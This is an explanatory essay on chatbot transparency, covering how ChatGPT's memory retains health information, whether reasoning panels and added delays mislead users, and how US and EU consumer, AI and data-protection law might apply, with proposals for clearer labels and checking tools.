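OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to. By October 2026, OpenAI was warning on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. Zaman and Hoque studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They collected the data in February 2026, before the new memory system, and used Llama 3.3, a language model, to look for health information in the chats and saved memories.

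It found personal health information in 21% of conversations and 41% of the memory logs, but the second figure is probably much too high. In 62% of those logs, the main disclosure was an age, gender or occupation that the model took to be context for a health question. The same model also gave each log a risk score, and 5,760 of the 7,051 logs got the lowest score, which was reserved for text with no personal health data. That leaves only 1,291 logs, or 18%, so the analysis counted at least 1,608 logs both as health disclosures and as having no personal health data.

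Zaman and Hoque also conclude that memory "disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic traits", but their numbers don't support this. Logs with high or extreme risk made up 3.63% of memory and 3.62% of conversations. Symptoms accounted for 16% of the health disclosures in chats but 4% of those in memory. The share for stigmatized conditions, such as addiction or HIV, fell from 8% to 5%. If anything, ChatGPT seems to have kept these subjects out of memory more often than other health information, as OpenAI said it was trying to do.

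The audit still found 135 memory logs about stigmatized conditions and 125 about symptoms. One example in the paper notes that a user was receiving outpatient treatment for opioid addiction, and another records a dry cough and an evening fever. The researchers replaced identifying details in these examples with invented ones. In the original chat, a cough belongs to a particular week, but an undated note can make it look like a chronic condition. This is a good reason for memories to change over time, though users would need to see the current version to know whether it had changed correctly.

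Remembered health information can also help. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led OpenAI's work on personalization, told Axios that she had asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. It used lab results she had uploaded earlier to recommend one more than a nurse had suggested, and the nurse agreed. Wadsworth Kaplan knew that ChatGPT had her results, but many users don't know what information it has about them.

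### What people expect memory to be

Some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees believed that memory ends with the chat. This belief is dangerous for someone deciding what to confide, because it makes the chat seem private by default. Memory displays could have corrected it, but only if people had looked at them. One participant had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it.

The 20 users interviewed for *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) saw ChatGPT's memory as detailed, accurate, emotionless and unable to forget. But when they learned what it had remembered about them, most found the reality worse than they had expected. They wanted memory to be easier to see and control.

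Someone who thinks ChatGPT forgets everything will tell it too much, while someone who thinks it remembers everything accurately may leave out an important fact, assuming ChatGPT already has it. OpenAI's help page also corrects the second belief, stating that memory does not keep every detail of every conversation.

One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study could see and delete memories on the screen but remained "skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database". This participant was closer to the truth than someone who assumed an empty list meant the data was gone, given the 30-day logs and the separate copies in chats and files.

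Both interview studies examined versions of ChatGPT that predate the current summary page, so they can't show whether the new displays have corrected any of these beliefs.

### The case for showing only highlights

OpenAI describes the memory summary as a way to "quickly glean the highlights" and suggests that users who want more detail ask ChatGPT. There are good reasons not to show everything. Willison's profile was already long in 2025, and the new system has to cover years of use. Few people would read a full list, and its length could make it hard to find the one line a user would want to remove. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for more transparency, acknowledge that more control can require more mental effort and lead to "privacy fatigue", in which people stop bothering to manage their data.

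This justifies showing a summary first, but not withholding the full stored text. A link to that text would not inconvenience casual readers. Asking ChatGPT is a poor substitute, because its reply can omit or misstate what the product has stored. The older list avoided this problem by displaying the notes themselves.

The case for an incomplete list is stronger for Sources. To show every factor behind a reply, OpenAI would have to know how much each part of the context affected the computation, and researchers can't yet measure that reliably. OpenAI could more easily list everything the product added to the context. That list would be longer and include items that made no difference to the reply, but OpenAI could verify it from its own records.

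Another approach is to let people set rules in advance. Xu and colleagues built a prototype in which a user picks categories, such as health, and the system keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory. In a test with 15 people that compared the prototype with deleting memories afterward, participants reported a clearer understanding of what the system would remember and why. A short list of rules is easier to read than a long list of memories, but it accurately describes what is kept out of memory only if the software recognizes every conversation that a rule should cover.

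OpenAI also has a commercial reason to show users more of what ChatGPT remembers. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot study in which people thought more highly of a chatbot with memory when they could see what it remembered.

Xu and colleagues found that users of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can all switch memory off, inspect and remove stored information, or start a temporary chat, which Claude calls incognito. The products have differed more in how they show memory being used. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude access to past chats through two search tools, and each search appeared in the conversation as a tool call. Willison welcomed this because he could see exactly when Claude was searching old chats and what it was looking for. A visible search does not show how much the results changed the answer, but a user who sees one before getting a picture of a dog with an unexpected sign in it has a good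 idea where the sign came from.

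## What disclosures the law requires and critics propose

Chat companies decide most of what they disclose about reasoning and memory. Neither US federal law nor EU law specifies what a "thinking" panel or a memory summary must contain. But both prohibit companies from deceiving their customers, and these decades-old general rules are the most likely to apply to a misleading display.

### The American test for deception

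Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) explained that a deception case has three elements:

- **A misleading act.** The company said something, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone in fact fell for it.
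- **A reasonable consumer.** The act would mislead someone behaving reasonably in the circumstances. A company isn't liable for every odd misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.
- **Materiality.** The point is likely to affect what people buy or how they use the product.

The FTC judges a message by its overall impression, which depends on layout as well as wording. If a message has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. The FTC (2016) later applied the same test to advertisements whose format disguises them as something else.

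#### A "thinking" panel that holds a summary

A chat app might have a panel headed "Thinking" that shows a second model's summary, written in the first person. The app might disclose only on a help page that this text is a summary.

The heading and the "I" imply that users are reading what the model wrote as it worked. The help page is a weak defence, because the FTC warns that accurate text may not remedy a false headline if people only glance at the headline. But the company can reply that the headline isn't false, since the summary is derived from the trace. It can also point out that omitting information isn't deceptive merely because consumers would have benefited from it.

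The second element needs evidence. When a claim is only implied, the FTC may have to show how people understand it, usually with a survey. The experiments on reasoning panels measured people's trust and their ability to find errors, not whether they took the text for a full record. That mistake is plausible, since at least one news outlet made it about o3-mini.

Materiality is the hardest element to establish for casual users. Someone planning a holiday would probably use the chatbot the same way after learning that the panel holds a summary, but a company that has promised its customers an audit trail would not. The FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view, so the same panel could be lawful in a consumer app and deceptive in a product sold for compliance work. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material, so a company that advertised "see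 exactly how it reached the answer" would face much greater legal risk than one that showed the panel without comment.

#### A delay added to make an answer seem considered

A company might hold a finished answer for nine seconds behind a pulsing cursor. The cursor is not an explicit claim, but the FTC's test covers practices as well as statements. If the company also displays the word "Thinking" during the delay, it is making a false statement.

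The experiment by Tan and colleagues offers some evidence of what people infer, since 43 of its 240 participants (18%) took the pause as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. That share may be enough to support a finding of deception, because a federal appeals court suggested in a 1973 case about Firestone tyres that misleading 10% or 15% of buyers could be. But those 43 people were commenting freely on a delay, and "processing" could mean many things.

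The same experiment casts doubt on materiality, since the delay didn't change how people used the chatbot or how much they trusted its information. But the company's intent could decide the question. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the seller intended to make it. An internal memo proposing to hold answers "so that they feel more thoughtful" would therefore provide much of the evidence missing from the user data. If a crowded server caused the same nine-second wait, there would be no such evidence of intent, and the case would be very weak.

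A delay added on purpose is thus the easier of the two to attack, even though reasoning summaries are much more common.

### The European rules on misleading practices

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) separates misleading actions from misleading omissions. Under Article 6, a commercial practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even when every statement is correct. Article 7 covers leaving out material information the consumer needs, hiding it, or providing it in an unclear or untimely way. Both articles apply only if the practice is likely to cause the consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made.

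The European Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* explains that the rules cover practices before, during and after a transaction. They can therefore apply to these displays even though users see them after signing up. Keeping a paid subscription is a transactional decision, and the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive extends the term to continuing to use a free service.

The question under Article 6 is whether the "thinking" panel deceives people about a main characteristic of the product. Article 7 may fit better, because the company discloses that the text is a summary only on a help page that few people open, which is arguably too unclear or too late. The regulator would also have to show that the average consumer, whom the law assumes to be reasonably observant, would have decided differently. People who pay for a higher tier to get a reasoning model may think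 the panel is part of what they are buying. The directive protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover a programmer who buys the tool for work.

European regulators would most naturally challenge the added delay under Article 6, since the pause could deceive people about the nature of the service. They don't have to prove intent, which helps if the deception is accidental. But they lack the FTC's presumption that an intended claim is material, so they would have to link the pause to a decision. In the French chatbot arena and in WildChat, slower replies made people less likely to continue. A company could cite those findings to argue that its pause reduced usage.

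### Enforcement so far

No regulator in the United States or the EU is known to have acted against a reasoning panel or an artificial chatbot delay. Free Press (2026), an American advocacy group, noted in a comment to the FTC that the agency's past AI cases concerned deceptive claims about the use of AI. One example in Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) is DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

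The closest precedent is a 2019 FTC case about a program that appeared to scan customers' computers for malware. The retailer Office Depot and its supplier Support.com agreed to pay a total of $35 million to settle the charges. According to the FTC, whether the program reported malware symptoms depended on whether the customer had ticked any of four boxes before the scan began. The scan shown on screen did not produce the result, just as an invented "thought" shown by a chatbot does not produce its answer. But Office Depot's customers then paid for repairs they didn't need, sometimes hundreds of dollars, and nobody has shown a comparable loss from a chatbot's pause.

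The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, sets out a broader theory of how AI products can deceive. It concerns companies that steer their models' answers towards undisclosed aims, particularly ideological ones. It doesn't address displays of reasoning or memory, but two of its principles could apply to them. The FTC holds that AI companies make implicit promises through the purpose of their products as well as through advertising. It also wants disclosures strong enough to counter any contrary impression from marketing or product design, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026). A "Thinking" label is part of a product's design, and a sentence in developer documentation is not a strong enough disclosure to counter the impression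 it gives.

The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argues that the proposal violates the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that disclaimers would make the problem worse. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, examined what the major AI companies promise and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for such cases. The free-speech objection is weaker for process displays. Whether a second model wrote the text in a panel is a fact about the product, which the FTC could establish without deciding whether any answer is true or balanced.

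### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the main European law on what AI products must disclose. According to the European Commission, it has applied since August 2, 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless that is obvious. A separate duty requires providers to mark generated content in a form that software can read. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers of existing systems until December 2, 2026 to meet the marking duty, but it did not delay the duty to inform people. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

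The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe the duty as a way to help people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust. But the duty only requires telling users that they are dealing with an AI. One of the Commission's own examples is "You are interacting with an AI system." That message doesn't tell users whether the reasoning they see is a summary, whether a delay was deliberate or what the product has stored about them.

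Under the guidelines, intermediate steps "such as reasoning and chain of thought" don't count as synthetic content, so companies need not mark them. It is less clear whether this exemption covers reasoning summaries, which a model writes for people to read. Even if companies must mark summaries, the mark would show only that an AI generated the text, which chatbot users already know.

The Commission's advice on format would also be useful for process displays. It considers a disclosure insufficient if it appears only in terms and conditions or documentation, which is where Anthropic and OpenAI explain their summaries. It also warns that people stop noticing a message they see all the time ("banner blindness"). It accepts a single prominent notice in most cases, though risky settings such as health or financial advice are likely to need reminders. The guidelines are not binding. Consumer law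 also applies, so a chatbot that complies with Article 50 can still break the directive on unfair practices.

### Platform, privacy and companion-chatbot laws

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It probably doesn't cover private conversations with a chatbot, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at its users' request, such as a social network or a marketplace. Article 25 also excludes practices that the EU's unfair-practices directive or data-protection law already covers, so a regulator would usually apply one of those anyway.

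That data-protection law, the GDPR, requires more disclosure about memory. Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. The EU's Court of Justice has held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data, and that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully. The right therefore extends to what a product has inferred about someone. An EU resident could demand a copy of a profile like Willison's hidden one, which included birdwatching and a count of "bad" interactions. ChatGPT's memory summary, which may leave details out, would not fully satisfy such a request.

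The right has practical limits. Users have to know to ask, and they get a file weeks later instead of a notice when they are about to confide something. In September 2026, the data export that Dash and colleagues relied on no longer seemed to include memory entries. A company may provide more in response to a formal request than through its export button, but many people will assume the export is complete. The GDPR also covers what a company stores better than it covers which stored item shaped a reply. It gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions only when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, which a restaurant suggestion does not have.

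California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not to bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. For users it knows are minors, the operator must by default repeat this at least every three hours and suggest a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue. Like Article 50, the law addresses the mistaken belief that a human is replying, which few US adults hold about chatbots. Neither law addresses the far more common belief that a chatbot looks up its answer in a database.

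### Design guidance that aims at confidence

These laws contain little about reasoning panels, but designers have written detailed guidelines for them. *Generative AI patterns: Thinking* (2026), from Amazon Web Services' public design system, recommends an expandable panel that is closed by default in chat products and shows how long the thinking took once it ends. It says reading the details helps users by "building confidence in the quality and relevance of the final response".

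Some of this guidance is stricter than any law. Under it, designers should not use the thinking display as a loading animation when the AI isn't doing additional reasoning. By that rule, the nine-second delay would need a plain spinner. The displayed text should also stay unchanged after the thinking ends, which prevents companies from tidying it up.

The guidance has no rule about labelling summaries. It describes the panel as making "invisible reasoning visible", but calls for the displayed thoughts to be brief, easy statements, which real traces seldom are. It recommends the panel for high-stakes work, among other uses. In its example, a user asks whether a security policy grants too much access, and the panel lists the faults found. The list is meant to leave the user better prepared to act on the answer, but it would look just as thorough if the check had missed a fault.

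In *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, Yocco, a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, is more open about the aim of reassurance. Yocco wants to replace words like "Loading" with specific updates, such as "Scanning the prices on Lufthansa and United to find anything under $600", and to give expert users a "Thinking Toggle" that opens the system's logs. Yocco says the toggle signals "I have nothing to hide; here are my raw logs", but also tells designers that they must first sanitize the logs to protect business secrets and security credentials. That precaution is sensible, but it means the logs are no longer raw and the company does have something to hide.

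Yocco also expects the toggle to build trust among people who never open it. That may well be true, and it is a reason for caution, because an unread panel can't help anyone find an error, so any trust it adds is unrelated to whether the answer is right. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, reasoning summaries raised trust without improving people's results, even when people had the text in front of them.

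### Five proposals

#### Name the summary and its author

The simplest change is to head the panel "Summary of reasoning, written by another model", which adds only a few words to the screen. McCanna's complaint about Claude Code suggests a similar change. Google's term "thought summaries" already identifies the text as a summary, but not as the work of another model.

The main objection to the proposed label is that it fixes the less important mistake, since readers may still assume that the trace matches the computation. The label could also add credibility if people mistake a second model for an independent checker. But developers who promise their customers an audit trail are the most exposed to harm from the current labels, and the proposed label would correct the belief that matters for them.

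#### Tie indicators to real events

Under this proposal, a product would show "Searching" only during a search and "Thinking" only while the model generates reasoning. Amazon's guidance contains part of this rule, and the developer on OpenAI's forum who wanted to use the model's own start signal had the same idea. Yocco describes the most complete version, a checklist for tasks such as a money transfer that marks each step "complete" only when the server reports it complete.

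Tying labels to events takes engineering time, because the server has to send a signal for every step and the interface has to keep track of them. The stronger objection is that it removes false displays but doesn't stop people from misreading accurate ones. Travel sites that really search for fares also benefit from the labor illusion, and the fact that a model spent time reasoning doesn't show that its answer depended on that reasoning.

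#### Ban artificial delay

Elgan objects to any fake pause, while Tan and colleagues would accept one that companies disclose or let users control. Users would lose almost nothing from a ban, since the pause only gives them a slightly higher opinion of the same text.

A ban on delays would be hard to define. Andes holds text back so that a server can work on someone else's question. A safety filter may hold an answer while checking it, and streaming text at a readable speed also delays it. Banning all of these would make products worse. A ban on delays meant to make an answer seem more considered would be better targeted, but the regulator would have to prove that purpose, and Section 5 arguably covers such delays already. Any ban should also exempt openly disclosed delays that give people time to think.

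#### Open the traces to users or auditors

The developers who lost access to Gemini's raw traces wanted it restored for everyone who builds on the model. Asimov's Addendum instead proposes different levels of access for businesses, researchers and regulators. The risks are the ones companies already cite, mainly copying by rivals and misuse.

The best objection to showing traces to ordinary users is that a trace may be unfaithful and may not help them catch errors. This objection is much weaker when the traces go to auditors. Unlike a user with a single conversation, an auditor can compare thousands of traces with the summaries users saw and measure how often a summary leaves out a step that mattered.

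Other transparency proposals would not show whether a particular reasoning summary was accurate. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, for example, wants companies to disclose the values and objectives built into their systems, their training data sources, their evaluation methods and how well their safeguards work. Those disclosures would describe how a company designed its model.

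#### List what memory displays leave out

Zhang and colleagues argue for more transparency about memory, and Yocco wants users to have a log and a plain list of what the product has concluded about them. ChatGPT's memory summary and Sources provide only part of this.

One drawback is privacy, since someone who shares a computer might not want an illness spelled out in the settings. The summary also can't list every item it omits without including those items, and a vague notice such as "some health information is not shown" reveals the subject without letting the user check the content. A link from the summary to the full stored text would avoid this problem, and in the EU the company may have to produce that text on request anyway.

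### Do labels and disclaimers change anything?

Several of these proposals assume that people will act on accurate information. The available experiments tested warnings about errors and labels about who wrote a text, not labels about a model's process, and their results are mixed.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some people that an AI had written it, others that a human had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far their views moved. This casts doubt on the theory behind Article 50 that knowing the source is an AI helps people adjust their trust, though persuasion on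 policy is only one kind of influence.

Warnings about errors do more, but they can also make people wary of correct advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities from images, see a language model's advice, and answer again. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had uncertain parts highlighted, and some didn't state the answer directly. These changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice but also warier of correct advice, so people generally didn't get better at telling when to follow it.

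A blanket warning such as "AI can make mistakes" appears on right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help people tell them apart. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and the warning makes people reject an extra 10% of all answers. They reject 10 more wrong answers, but also 90 more right ones. As the AI gets more accurate, people reject more right answers for each wrong one they catch.

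A warning can work better if it varies with the answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. This wording reduced but did not eliminate their reliance on its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The most human-sounding warning worked best, although "I'm not sure" also implies a mind that knows its own doubts.

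No comparable experiment has tested the disclosures "This is a summary written by another model" or "This answer was ready seven seconds ago". Chen and colleagues proposed a test for streaming that would come close, in which half the participants learn that software sets the pace.

### The case for checking tools

A label can make people doubt an answer without giving them any way to resolve the doubt, which is the best argument for working on tools that help them check. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC cites an AI developer's finding that users accept more than 90% of outputs without fact-checking. If checking is that rare, making it quicker could matter more than giving people another reason to do it.

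Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested one such tool in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. People researched cars using either ordinary web search or a search tool built on a language model. With the language model they were faster, and about as accurate when its information was reliable, but they relied too much on it when it was wrong. In a second experiment, the tool coloured parts of its answers according to the model's confidence. People then spotted wrong information substantially more often and made better decisions, while most other measures stayed the same. Bo and colleagues also used highlighting and found less benefit, perhaps because a doubtful step in a logic puzzle is harder to check than a doubtful figure for a car's cargo space, which people can easily look up.

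Other tools make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people, some of whom had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask for it or wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction will tend to drop those designs and keep a reasoning summary that people enjoy. Two-sided explanations, which argue for and against an answer, may meet the same resistance.

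Yocco's interviews with insurance underwriters show that people want to check a result when it surprises them. An underwriter who expects a premium of $500 to $600 accepts $550 at once. If the system returns $900, the underwriter wants to know why, but the explanation has disappeared with the progress bar, so they redo the quote by hand. Yocco proposes a lasting record of how the system arrived at the price, with links to its sources. That would help with the $900 quote, but not with a wrong quote of $550, because nobody would think to look it up. A highlight on a doubtful figure might draw the underwriter's attention to it.

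Checking tools also can't replace labels for decisions that don't depend on whether an answer is right. Someone deciding whether to mention an illness to ChatGPT needs to know what it will keep, and a programmer promising a client an audit trail needs to know that the panel holds a summary. An accurate label could be enough in both cases, because the person can act on the information immediately.
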